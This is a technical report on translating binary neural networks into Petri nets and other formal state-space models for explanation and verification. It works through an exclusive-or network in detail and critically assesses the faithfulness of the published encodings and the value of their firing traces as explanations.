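# Formal state-space methods for explaining neural networks

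## Networks, states and what an explanation should provide

A formal state-space method rewrites a trained neural network as a model made of explicit states and the steps between them. Engineers have long built such models of circuits and communication protocols to find out exactly what a system can and cannot do. Researchers have tried several kinds for neural networks. A Petri net moves tokens around a diagram, one step of the computation at a time. A decision diagram represents a yes-or-no function by branching on one input after another, and a finite-state machine moves between a fixed set of states as it reads a sequence. Each is meant to let a person see why the network gave its answer. This may not work, because an exact copy of an unreadable network may be just as unreadable, and a copy of a large network may be too big to build or analyse.

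### Neural networks and the binary kind

A feed-forward neural network computes its output in layers. The input layer holds the numbers that describe a case, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, which training has fixed, and adds up the products, often together with a constant called the bias. The total is the neuron's pre-activation. A simple function then turns the pre-activation into the neuron's output, its activation, which goes on to the next layer. For a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b:

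s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b (pre-activation)

a = σ(s) (activation, where σ is the chosen function)

The last layer's activations are the prediction.

In an ordinary network, all these quantities are real numbers, which a computer stores with limited precision. In a binary neural network, each weight and activation is either −1 or +1. Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, gave a method for training such networks. They kept a real-valued copy of every weight during training, because each learning step is too small to represent as a change in a two-valued weight, but they used only the signs to compute the network's output. The activation function, Sign(s), is +1 if s is zero or more and −1 otherwise. They wanted networks that could run on cheap hardware, since multiplying signs takes a single bitwise operation.

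The loss in accuracy was small on easy tasks. Their better binary network misclassified 0.96% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set, against 0.94% for a conventional network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the best error rates were 10.15% for a binary network and 7.62% for a conventional one. Ten years later *SURGE* (2026), a paper on training binary networks, still describes the accuracy gap between binary and full-precision networks as non-negligible.

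*From Constraints to Causality* (Chan, Tarraf and colleagues, 2026) uses a small binary network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases. The first hidden neuron has input weights −1 and +1, the second has +1 and −1, and both feed the output through a weight of −1. For the input (−1, −1), the first neuron's pre-activation is (−1)(−1) + (+1)(−1) = 0, and the second's is also 0. Both activations are therefore Sign(0) = +1. The output neuron's sum is (−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) = −2, which gives a prediction of −1. Over all four inputs, the network returns +1 exactly when the two inputs differ, so it computes exclusive or.

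All four of this network's answers flip if Sign(0) is −1 instead of +1. The formula printed by Chan and colleagues gives −1, but their worked results use +1, as do Courbariaux and colleagues and Tarraf, Chan and colleagues (2026) in *Eventizing Traditionally Opaque Binary Neural Networks as 1-safe Petri net Models*. Anyone who writes a formal model of a network has to settle such details, because a model that uses the wrong convention, however exact, describes a different network.

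Binary values make exact discrete modelling practical because there are so few of them. A neuron with no bias, whose n inputs and weights are all −1 or +1, can have only n + 1 different pre-activations. With two inputs, these are −2, 0 and +2. A modeller can give each possible value its own symbol, whereas a 32-bit number would need about four billion symbols. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) used the binary values to write a whole network as a formula of true-or-false variables. By their account, this was the first exact Boolean representation of a deep network.

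Exact results are harder to obtain for real-valued networks. Jia and Rinard (2020) point out in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* that the programs that prove properties of those networks ignore the rounding errors of computer arithmetic. Other researchers have exploited these errors to fool networks that such a program had certified as robust. Binary networks avoid most of this problem, but they still contain some real numbers. Many of them rescale each pre-activation by constants learned in training. Since the sum itself is a whole number, Jia and Rinard can round the resulting threshold without changing the result. For example, a whole number is at least 3.7 exactly when it is at least 4. The inputs may not be binary either. Pixels have many brightness levels, which a modeller must either represent or reduce beforehand. Chan and colleagues assume inputs of −1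 and +1 from the start.

### States and state spaces

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that determines what it can do next. A transition is a step from one state to another, and the state space is the set of all states the system can reach, together with the transitions between them.

Murata's *Petri Nets*, the standard tutorial from 1989, uses a vending machine as an example. The machine accepts nickels (5 cents) and dimes (10 cents), sells chocolate bars for 15 and 20 cents, and holds at most 20 cents. Its state is the amount of money inside, which can be 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 cents. A nickel moves it up one state, a dime moves it up two, and a sale returns it to 0. This gives nine transitions: four for nickels, three for dimes and two for sales.

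A customer can reach 15 cents with three nickels, with a nickel and then a dime, or with a dime and then a nickel. The machine behaves identically afterwards, so all three histories lead to the same state. The list of transitions in a particular run is called its trace, so these are three different traces. With the complete state space, one can also settle questions about every possible run. For example, no sequence of coins buys a bar for 10 cents, because no sale transition starts from the 10-cent state. Whether a system can get from its starting state to some other state is a question of reachability.

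In machine learning, "state-space" also describes a family of neural networks called state-space sequence models, of which the language-model architecture Mamba is the best known. These models keep a list of real numbers and update it at each step through a text, using equations borrowed from control theory. The name refers to the form of those equations, and nobody enumerates the states. The methods in this report enumerate discrete states, or reason about them as a set, whatever the network's architecture.

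### Petri nets

A diagram like the vending machine's represents the state of the whole system as a single point. This becomes awkward when a system has many parts that act independently, like the neurons in one layer, because every combination of their conditions needs its own point. Carl Adam Petri's 1962 dissertation led to a notation that spreads the state across the diagram instead.

A Petri net has places, drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as boxes. Arcs (arrows) run only from places to transitions or from transitions to places. Places hold tokens, and the number of tokens in each place, called the marking, is the state of the net. Formally, the net is a tuple (P, T, F, M₀), where P is the set of places, T is the set of transitions, F is the set of arcs and M₀ is the initial marking.

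One rule governs all movement. A transition is enabled, meaning that it may fire, when each of its input places holds at least one token. When it fires, it removes a token from every input place and adds one to every output place. If M is the marking before and M′ the marking after, then for each place p and the firing transition t:

M′(p) = M(p) − W(p, t) + W(t, p)

Here W(p, t) is 1 if an arc runs from p to t and 0 otherwise, and W(t, p) is defined the same way for arcs from t to p. Murata's version also allows heavier arcs that move several tokens at once. When several transitions are enabled, the rule does not specify which fires first. A net is 1-safe if no place ever holds more than one token in any marking the net can reach. Each place then works like a statement that is true or false at a given moment.

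An AND gate, which outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 0, makes a good first net. Let the inputs be A and B and the output C. Each gets two places, one per value, so that a token in A1 means "A is 1" and a token in A0 means "A is 0". A single place per input, with an empty place standing for 0, would not do, because an ordinary transition reacts only to tokens that are present and cannot test for their absence. The gate needs four transitions, one for each row of its truth table:

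| Transition | Takes tokens from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| t00 | A0 and B0 | C0 |
| t01 | A0 and B1 | C0 |
| t10 | A1 and B0 | C0 |
| t11 | A1 and B1 | C1 |

Suppose A is 1 and B is 0. With the places in the order A0, A1, B0, B1, C0, C1, the initial marking is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Transition t11 cannot fire because B1 has no token, and t00 and t01 cannot fire because A0 has none. Only t10 is enabled. Firing it subtracts (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and adds (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), which leaves the marking (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The only token is now in C0, so the output is 0, and the net stops because no transition is enabled. The trace is the single entry t10.

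A single net can cover every input combination if each input has a starting place, with a token in it, and two transitions that move the token to the place for 0 or the place for 1. Each input is then undecided, 0 or 1, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 markings before the gate fires, and two more for the possible outputs. All 11 are 1-safe. The net has eight complete traces for only four input combinations because A and B can receive their values in either order, which does not affect the result. With n inputs, the same construction reaches 3ⁿ + 2 markings, or about 59,000 for ten inputs. This rapid growth is called state explosion.

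### Available numbers, missing reasons

Anyone who has a neural network can print its weights and record every pre-activation and activation for any input, without using a Petri net. For the exclusive-or network above, that means six weights and, per input, three pre-activations and three activations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) separates two meanings of "black box": a function that its owner keeps secret, and a function too complicated for any human to comprehend. Formal models address the complexity, but a change of notation does nothing about secrecy, which is a legal and commercial matter.

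Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people who build networks have every weight and operation and can inspect any intermediate value, yet cannot explain how a network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to these. They argue that understanding requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found comparably short rules for Go, and researchers had not managed to compress the image-recognition networks of the time below roughly 100,000 parameters. If Lillicrap and Kording are right, rewriting a network's computation as a formal model can reveal a short description only if one exists.

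Recent experiments in which language models read network weights fit this picture fairly well. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small networks that had learned to play simple video games. Astra had no tools and could not run the networks. It named the familiar games every time, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. For three games that the researchers set up themselves and trained networks to play, it recovered the layout of the board in every run but mostly missed how the game worked. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, for instance, it described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand there and use the "do nothing" action to hit it. A person can see much the same layout in a plain heatmap of the first layer's weights.

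In another case from the same study, the weights were enough. Astra had also written a network for the game Breakout directly, without training, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were non-zero. Two language models, which could analyse the weights with code but not run the network, translated it back into short programs. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. The network was based on a plan, to work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there, and the weights still reflected that plan. The study was a three-day sprint with a handful of runs per task, so its exact success rates are weak evidence. The contrast between the two cases is still informative because access to the weights was equally complete in both.

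### Three demands on an explanation

An explanation therefore has to add something to the list of numbers while remaining as accurate as the list. It should be faithful to the network, understandable to a person, and applicable to more than the input that prompted it. A method can do well on any of these and badly on the others.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model arrived at it. Neither asking people whether an explanation looks right nor measuring whether it helps them can detect that it is false. For example,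 they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlighted content words and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Researchers rely on indirect tests instead, and these can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

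Formal models have the advantage that their faithfulness can be checked. A model is faithful if it gives the network's output on every input, but it may still compute that output differently. For example, a single binary neuron with weights +1 and +1 and a bias of −1 computes AND if −1 stands for 0. Its pre-activation is −3, −1 or +1, depending on the input. The Petri net for the AND gate gives the same outputs, but nothing in it corresponds to those three values. It is therefore faithful to the neuron but not step-by-step faithful, which would require the intermediate values to match as well. In a more serious example from Rudin, a rule that mentions race might reproduce the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history, since these correlate with race, but the rule would badly misdescribe what the model computes.

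Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be strictly faithful, arguing that an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. That argument does not apply to exact rewriting, which approximates nothing. However, Rudin remarks that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. Rudin takes this to be the case where the original was already interpretable. But a Petri net with a million places could match a network at every step and still be of no use to a reader, so perfect faithfulness is not sufficient to make an explanation useful.

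Whether a person can follow a model depends partly on its size. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The size of the whole model and the length of one run can differ enormously, since a decision tree may have thousands of branches while any single case passes through ten of them. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently readable, and that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. In a large network, a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, as Christoph Molnar notes in the *Methods Overview* chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, and no human can trace them.

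Besides size, Lipton considers whether each part of a model has an intuitive meaning, a property he calls decomposability. The AND gate has this property. For example, a token in A1 means that the first input is 1. A place in a larger net might mean "hidden neuron 212 has activation +1". That statement is precise, but a doctor can't learn anything about the patient from it unless someone also knows what neuron 212 responds to. Formal rewriting gives every intermediate value a location and a name, but it does not supply an intuitive meaning.

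Coverage, meaning how many inputs an explanation accounts for, is the requirement most easily overlooked. The trace t10 accounts for one input of the gate, A = 1 and B = 0. The explanation "B is 0, so the output is 0 whatever A is" accounts for two inputs, and arguably explains the first better than the trace does. "The output is 1 only when both inputs are 1" accounts for all four. Molnar's textbook makes a related distinction between local methods, which explain individual predictions, and global methods, which describe a model's average behaviour over a dataset, though an average is weaker than a statement that holds for every input. A network that reads black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, around 10²³⁶. That is too many to cover one trace at a time, so wider coverage requires statements about whole groups of inputs.

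Most existing work on explanation follows one of two other routes. The first is post-hoc explanation, which applies a separate method to a model after training. Many of these methods alter the input, measure how the output changes, and report which features seemed to matter. The second is interpretability by design, which restricts training to models that people can read directly, such as short decision trees. Rudin recommends such models for high-stakes decisions, while Jacovi and Goldberg caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing.

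A Petri net built from a trained network is also post-hoc by this definition. Unlike most post-hoc explanations, it can reproduce the network's computation exactly, but this exactness also makes it as large as the network.

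## How a binary network is turned into a Petri net

A token carries no number and is either in a place or absent from it, so a Petri net that does a neuron's arithmetic needs a way to represent quantities such as −2 or 0.4 with tokens. Researchers have tried several encodings since about 1990. The choice affects how large the net becomes and how much of the network's computation a reader can see in it.

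### Earlier Petri nets of neural networks

*Neuron Type Processor Modeling Using Timed Petri Net* (Habib and Newcomb, 1990) presents an early model of a single digital neuron. The model is built from standard subnets, and a neuron with more inputs uses more of them.

In *Implementation of a Neural Network Using Simulator and Petri Nets*, Nenkov and Spasova (2016) trained a small network in a simulator to compute exclusive or, a popular test because a single neuron of the usual kind cannot compute it. They drew a Petri net with eight places, one for each combination of the two inputs and the output. The number of tokens in a place is the number of those three values that equal 1, so a place with zero or two tokens represents a correct answer, and a place with one or three represents a wrong one. This follows from the definition of exclusive or, whatever the network's weights are. The net sorts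 the possible results but does not compute any weighted sums, and Nenkov and Spasova left training for later work.

Coloured Petri nets can represent numbers directly because each token carries a data value, such as a real number or a list. In *Redes de Petri Coloridas Para Representação do Conhecimento*, Albuquerque (2023) used them to build a network with one hidden layer that learns by backpropagation, the standard method of working backwards from the output error to the change each weight needs. Albuquerque compared its learning with that of a conventional Matlab program on six datasets, on subjects from iris flowers to robot navigation. The net stays compact because short programs on its arcs do the arithmetic. But the firing of a transition shows only the input and output values, so a reader has to study the program to see how the output was calculated.

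The Newcastle University group behind the exclusive-or example worked on the Tsetlin machine, a learning method in which simple AND rules vote on the answer, before it turned to neural networks. *Self-timed Reinforcement Learning using Tsetlin Machine* (Wheeldon, Yakovlev and Shafik, 2021) sketches the machine's hardware in diagrams that resemble Petri nets, though it warns that the notation is "not a formalism". *Design of Event-Driven Tsetlin Machines Using Safe Petri Nets* (Chan, Wheeldon and colleagues, 2024) models the machine's complete behaviour, including its learning, as a 1-safe net. *ANIMATE* (Chan, Tarraf and colleagues, 2026) automates the design of such nets. A Tsetlin machine suits a 1-safe net because it learns by moving small automata between a finite number of states. A binary neural network is harder to model because it learns by making small changes to real-valued weights.

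The group published two encodings of binary networks in 2026. In February, Tarraf and colleagues modelled training together with inference (computing a prediction). In November, *From Constraints to Causality* encoded inference alone, for a network with fixed weights. Both encodings use ordinary tokens and represent arithmetic by giving each possible value its own place. The November encoding is easier to follow.

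### From an input to a product

The net begins with a loader, which reads a dataset one row at a time. Every feature must be −1 or +1, so other data must be converted first. For each feature, the loader has one transition that sets it to −1 and another that sets it to +1. In normal use, the dataset determines which one fires. For verification, Chan and colleagues leave the choice open, so that an analysis of the net covers every possible input.

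A transition removes the tokens it uses, so a single token for "x₁ is +1" could not feed two neurons. The set transition therefore produces one token for each hidden neuron to use, and another that stays in a value place as a record of the input. In the exclusive-or network, setting x₁ to +1 produces three tokens. To start, the neurons also need a start token, which the features_ready transition releases only once every feature has a value. After the prediction, reset transitions clear the value places and the loader moves to the next row.

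Multiplication works much like the AND gate. A feature and a weight can each be −1 or +1, so there are four combinations, and each has its own transition. Two of the transitions lead to the place "the product is +1" and two to the place "the product is −1". For example, the transition for −1 × +1 needs a token in "x₁ is −1" and one in "the weight is +1", and puts a token in "the product is −1".

The weight must remain after this step because the network uses it again for the next input. Chan and colleagues therefore connect it by a read arc, which requires a token to be present but does not remove it. The read arc is a convenience, since a loop of two ordinary arcs has the same effect, one taking the token from the place and the other putting it back (*Continuous Petri Nets Faithfully Fluidify Most Permissive Boolean Networks*, 2025). A trained weight is a token in a fixed place. The exclusive-or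 network has six weights, and the same places, transitions and arcs could represent any of the 2⁶ = 64 networks of its shape if the six weight tokens started in different places.

### From products to a prediction

With two inputs, each hidden neuron adds two products. The sum segment again has one transition per combination of product values. Each transition takes one token from each product and puts one token in the place for −2, 0 or +2. Both mixed combinations, −1 with +1 and +1 with −1, lead to the place for 0. The token in that place doesn't show which product was negative, but the trace contains the name of the transition that fired.

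The Sign segment has three transitions, one for each possible sum. The transition for −2 leads to the activation −1, and those for 0 and +2 lead to +1. Another multiplication segment then applies the neuron's output weight. The output neuron adds the two results, and a final Sign segment turns the total into the prediction. After loading, one prediction takes twelve firings, five for each hidden neuron and two for the output.

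A neuron can also be represented with fewer places and transitions. *Continuous Petri Nets Faithfully Fluidify Most Permissive Boolean Networks* deals with Boolean networks, which are sets of true-or-false variables that update one another. It also uses two places per variable, but it writes the condition for changing a variable as a list of alternative clauses and gives each clause one transition. The same method would work for a binary neuron, which is a true-or-false function of its inputs. The net would go straight from the inputs to the activation, with no places for the products or the sum. It would be faithful, but not step by step, because it would leave out the intermediate values that the Newcastle encoding uses extra places and transitions to keep visible.

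Chan and colleagues assemble the whole net by connecting the output places of each segment to the input places of the next, following the network's layout. The two hidden neurons can be computed in any order or at the same time, but the output sum requires both results. In a deeper network, each neuron likewise adds up products from the previous layer. A Petri net includes its own execution rule, whereas standard file formats such as ONNX, which also describe a network as a graph of operations, need separate software to execute it. The encoding so far covers only fully connected layers, not the convolution and pooling layers common in image recognition.

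### The exclusive-or network by hand

The network has these six weights:

| | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

If s₁ and s₂ are the hidden pre-activations, a₁ and a₂ the activations, and Z the output neuron's sum, then:

s₁ = −x₁ + x₂

s₂ = x₁ − x₂

Z = −a₁ − a₂

The prediction is Sign(Z). Filling in the four inputs, with Sign(0) = +1 except in the last column, gives:

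| x₁, x₂ | s₁, s₂ | a₁, a₂ | Z | Prediction | Prediction if Sign(0) = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | 0, 0 | +1, +1 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| −1, +1 | +2, −2 | +1, −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| +1, −1 | −2, +2 | −1, +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| +1, +1 | 0, 0 | +1, +1 | −2 | −1 | +1 |

Neuron 1 outputs −1 only for the input (+1, −1), and neuron 2 only for (−1, +1). The network predicts +1 exactly when one of them outputs −1.

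All four answers depend on Sign(0), because both hidden sums are 0 when the inputs are equal, and Z is 0 when they differ. Under the other rule, Sign(0) = −1, so equal inputs make both hidden activations −1, which gives Z = +2 and a prediction of +1. Unequal inputs still give Z = 0, but the prediction is now −1. The network then tests whether its inputs are equal, which is the opposite of exclusive or.

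The −1 in the definition printed by Chan and colleagues is presumably a slip, since their description of the encoding uses +1 and cites that definition as its source. The choice matters so much here because each neuron in this network has two inputs. A sum of −1s and +1s can be 0 only if it has an even number of terms, so a network whose neurons all had an odd number of inputs would give the same answers under either rule.

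The complete net has 66 places and 60 transitions. The arithmetic accounts for 45 of the transitions, counting one per combination of values: 24 for the six multiplications, 12 for the three sums and 9 for the three Sign steps. The other 15 must belong to loading, resetting and control. Fourteen of the 45 can never fire. Twelve of these multiply by a weight value that the network does not have. The other two handle Z = +2, which would require both hidden neurons to output −1 for the same input, and no row of the table shows this. The net therefore implies that Z is never +2 for any input, but finding this out takes a reachability analysis or a check of the table.

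### Checks on the inference net

Chan and colleagues checked whether the Petri net behaves like a reference program with the same weights. If the network misclassifies an input, the Petri net should misclassify it in the same way.

They first ran the net on all four inputs, and its answer matched the reference program's each time. But the net allows many firing orders, and a different order could still end in a wrong prediction. So they also used MPSat, a verification program, to search for any reachable marking that combines an input with the wrong output. A marking can show both because the value places still hold the input when the prediction appears. The loader can repeat its cycle indefinitely, so the search also covered errors that a token left over from the previous input might cause.

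MPSat found no such marking. An empty result could also mean that the net never reaches a prediction, so Chan and colleagues confirmed that the correct output is reachable for each input. They also verified that the net is 1-safe, because a second token in a place would make the marking ambiguous, for example by mixing a value from the current input with one left over from the last. Each search took less than a tenth of a second.

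The result covers every input and every order of firing for this network, so no untested case remains in which the net and the program could disagree. It also shows that the reference program used Sign(0) = +1, because a program that followed the printed definition would have disagreed with the net on all four inputs.

However, the search compared only inputs and predictions, not the hidden values. The argument that the Petri net matches the network step by step is based on how the net is built, with one segment per operation. The published traces support this for two of the four inputs. The sums are 0, 0 and −2 for (−1, −1), and +2, −2 and 0 for (−1, +1), as in the table above. Chan and colleagues compare these two traces to find which neuron was responsible for the changed answer.

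The result also does not carry over to other networks. Larger networks have too many possible inputs to run them all, so a general guarantee would require a proof that the translation is correct for every network. Chan and colleagues propose to build this proof from the parts, by showing that each segment is correct and that connecting correct segments gives a correct net. They have not done this yet, and they expect the main difficulty to be where parallel segments join.

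### Modelling the training

Training is much harder to put into a Petri net. The real-valued weights behind the binary ones have far too many possible values for each value to have its own place, so Tarraf and colleagues store each weight as 32 bits, with two places per bit, one for 0 and one for 1. The bits follow the usual floating-point layout, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. For example, 0.6 is 1.2 × 2⁻¹, and the fraction bits store the 0.2.

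Before training starts, transitions set the bits to random values. The net then sets the binary weight to +1 if the sign bit is 0, or to −1 if the sign bit and at least one other bit are 1. Floating-point numbers also include a "negative zero", with a sign bit of 1 and zeros elsewhere. A separate transition turns it into +1, in line with Sign(0) = +1.

The example network has the same shape as the one above, and the net trains it on the four exclusive-or cases in a fixed order. After each prediction, the net computes the hinge loss, a measure of error:

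L = max(0, 1 − yZ)

Here y is the correct answer, −1 or +1, and Z is the output sum before the last Sign step, which can be −2, 0 or +2. The loss is 0 when Z has the same sign as y and 3 when it has the opposite sign. When Z is 0, the loss is 1 whether the prediction is right or wrong.

The next step is to find each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. If v is a neuron's output weight, a its activation and w its weight on input x, the rules are:

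∂L/∂Z = −y if yZ < 1, and 0 otherwise

gradient for v = ∂L/∂Z × a

gradient for w = ∂L/∂Z × v × x

Strictly, the gradient for w should include the slope of the Sign function. That slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so an exact calculation would never change the weight. Binary networks get round this with a straight-through estimator, which replaces the true slope with a convenient one. Tarraf and colleagues treat the slope of a neuron's activation as 1. The gradient also has to pass from the binary weight to the real-valued weight behind it, and for this step they use 1 if the real-valued weight lies between −1 and +1, and 0 if it lies outside that range. Finally, the net subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η:

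W_new = W − η × gradient

Suppose the network has the six binary weights above and receives the input (−1, +1), for which y is +1. It correctly predicts +1, but Z is 0, so the loss is 1 and ∂L/∂Z is −1. For neuron 1's weight on x₂, the gradient is (−1) × (−1) × (+1) = +1. If the real-valued weight is 0.4 and η is 0.6, the new weight is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the binary weight flips from +1 to −1 despite the correct prediction.

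This one subtraction takes a long series of firings in the Petri net. The net compares the two numbers bit by bit, starting with the most significant, determines that 0.6 is larger, and sets the sign of the result to negative. It shifts the fraction of 0.4 by two positions and that of 0.6 by one to line up their digits, then subtracts bit by bit, carrying where necessary. The difference, 0.2, is 1.6 × 2⁻³, so the net shifts the digits back by three positions and records the new exponent as 127 − 3 = 124, since the format stores exponents with 127 added. Tarraf and colleagues restrict the weights to values between −2 and 2 to avoid shifting in both directions.

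The training net updates all six weights in parallel and processes the next input only after every update has finished. It has 8,243 places, mainly because of the floating-point arithmetic, whereas the inference encoding of a network of the same shape has 66.

### A net that records the values

In the training net, each value disappears as soon as the next step has used its token. Tarraf and colleagues therefore add a second net to record the values. They connect the main net's transitions to places in the recording net, so that each calculation also leaves a token there. For each training case, the recording net holds every bit of the real-valued weights before and after the update, the binary weights, the result of each inference step, the loss, all the gradients and their products with the learning rate. It also holds the current input, the correct and predicted outputs, and the number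 of epochs (passes through the four training cases) so far. The net clears most of these places before the next case, so keeping a full history requires reading them out after each case.

This is the most literal way to get a network's weights and activations from a Petri net. Unlike the entries in an ordinary log of the same numbers, the recording net's entries are part of the formal model, so a verification tool can, in principle, search for a marking in which, for example, the loss is 0 and a certain gradient is nonzero.

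### Where the training net departs from the reference

Tarraf and colleagues checked the training net at three levels: single segments, the inference and training components, and the whole system. They report that it is 1-safe and free of deadlock, meaning that at least one transition is enabled in every marking it reaches. The training net should cycle through its four cases indefinitely, so stopping would be a fault, whereas the AND gate's net is supposed to stop when it has its answer. They checked by simulation that steps happen in the right order and that tokens reach the right places. Simulation covers only the runs carried out, so these results are weaker evidence than an exhaustive search would give.

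Tarraf and colleagues also compared the net's numbers with those of the network it is supposed to represent, which none of these checks does. They ran the net for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.6, alongside a reference program with the same starting weights. The running average of the loss was the same for both until about epoch 3, when the curves separated. The net's loss later rose gradually towards the reference, but it was still roughly 10% lower after 100 epochs.

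The net's lower loss shows that it is not a faithful copy, which would have had the same loss throughout. Tarraf and colleagues conclude that the net predicts correctly and that the discrepancy comes from the weight update, though they do not identify the faulty operation. One possible cause is rounding, since standard floating-point arithmetic rounds each result to the nearest number it can represent, while the net discards digits that move past the end of its storage. This tiny difference matters only if a weight is almost exactly at a threshold, which can happen because all the steps have the same size. For example, a weight that starts close to 0, goes down by 0.6 and comes back up by 0.6 is close to 0 again, and its last few bits can then determine its sign. A wiring mistake in one of the many arithmetic segments would also explain the discrepancy. Comparing the recording net's bits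 with the reference program's could settle the matter, because the first update in which they differ would show where the error enters.

Whatever its cause, a small error can grow quickly. Once a single binary weight has the wrong sign, the activations, the gradients and all later updates may change too. The estimator can also make the two models diverge, because a weight outside the range from −1 to +1 has a gradient of 0 and stops changing. If a weight is 0.99 in one model and 1.01 in the other, it can keep changing only in the first.

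Even similar loss curves would not have been strong evidence of faithfulness. The lowest average loss that a network of this shape can reach on exclusive or (XOR) with six binary weights is 0.5. The network in the table above reaches this minimum and answers all four cases correctly. A network with input weights (+1, +1) for one neuron and (−1, −1) for the other, and output weights of +1, also reaches it but gets two cases wrong. Two models could therefore have the same loss but differ on half of their predictions. A proper test would compare the weights after every update.

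Tarraf and colleagues describe the behaviour of the two models as similar, which is fair for this one run, but the training net exactly models a training procedure that differs from the reference program's. If an engineer used the net to find out why a weight in the reference network had ended up negative, it would give a complete history of updates, but those might not be the updates that produced that weight. The inference encoding avoids this problem because it takes the finished weights as given. It can reproduce how a trained network reaches its answer, but not how the weights got their values.

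## What a trace of the computation explains

Chan and colleagues want their Petri net to explain the network's decisions as well as reproduce them. To demonstrate this, they compare two runs of the exclusive-or network. The reference run has the input (−1, −1) and the prediction −1. The other run changes the second feature, giving the input (−1, +1) and the prediction +1. They use the verification program MPSat to check whether the net can reach this opposite prediction, and MPSat returns a firing sequence that does. They then compare the two traces by hand to find where the change takes effect.

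### Two runs side by side

The table gives the results of the twelve firings after loading. It also includes a third run, not in the original paper, in which the first feature changes instead.

| Step | (−1, −1) | (−1, +1) | (+1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, product with x₁ | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Neuron 1, product with x₂ | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Neuron 1, sum | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Neuron 1, activation | +1 | +1 | −1 |
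| Neuron 1, times output weight | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Neuron 2, product with x₁ | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Neuron 2, product with x₂ | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Neuron 2, sum | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Neuron 2, activation | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Neuron 2, times output weight | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Output sum | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Changing x₂ alters the sums of both hidden neurons. Neuron 1's sum rises from 0 to +2, but Sign returns +1 for both values, so its activation stays the same. Neuron 2's sum falls from 0 to −2, which flips its activation. That moves the output sum from −2 to 0 and the prediction from −1 to +1. Chan and colleagues conclude that, at this input, x₂ affects the decision only through Neuron 2's threshold.

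This is correct only because it is restricted to one input and one feature. If x₁ changes instead, Neuron 1 flips and Neuron 2 absorbs the change. Changing x₂ from a different starting input, (+1, +1), also flips Neuron 1. An engineer who saw only the published pair of traces might conclude that only Neuron 2 matters, although the two neurons have symmetric roles in the network.

The traces also differ in more places than the conclusion suggests. Nine of the twelve firings use different transitions in the two published runs, including the Sign steps of both neurons. To single out Neuron 2, a reader has to check which of these differences changed a neuron's activation. Even the run on (+1, +1), which has the same hidden activations and prediction as the reference run, differs from it in six firings.

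### The case for traces, premise by premise

Chan and colleagues argue that the firing sequence explains more than a constraint solver or activation values would. A constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, would report only that the changed input gives a different output. Activation values would show only what each neuron put out. The firing sequence lists the steps in order and shows that the prediction depended on Neuron 2's Sign step and that Neuron 1 absorbed the change. Tarraf and colleagues had made a similar argument in February, writing that solvers struggle to capture the fine-grained dependencies between events.

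Solvers compute more than they usually print. An exact formula for a multi-layer network normally has variables for the hidden neurons, as the encoding by Narodytska and colleagues does, and a solution assigns a value to every variable. Even if a solver returned only the input, running the network once on that input would recover everything else, because the network is deterministic. MPSat itself uses a Boolean solver and turns the solution back into a firing sequence.

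The example contradicts the premise about activations. The hidden activations are (+1, +1) in the reference run and (+1, −1) in the other, so they are enough to identify Neuron 2 as the one whose output changed. The pre-activations go from (0, 0) to (+2, −2), which shows that Neuron 1's sum also changed but did not cross its threshold. An ordinary log contains both sets of values. The weights and the input determine every product and sum, and therefore which transitions fire, so a trace contains no value that a full log lacks.

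A firing sequence lists the steps in a single order, although the two neurons work independently. Each neuron can compute its two products in either order, and the five firings of one neuron can interleave with the five of the other in 252 ways. The net therefore allows 2 × 2 × 252 = 1,008 sequences for the same input. The tool returns an arbitrary one of them, so nothing can be concluded from Neuron 1 firing first.

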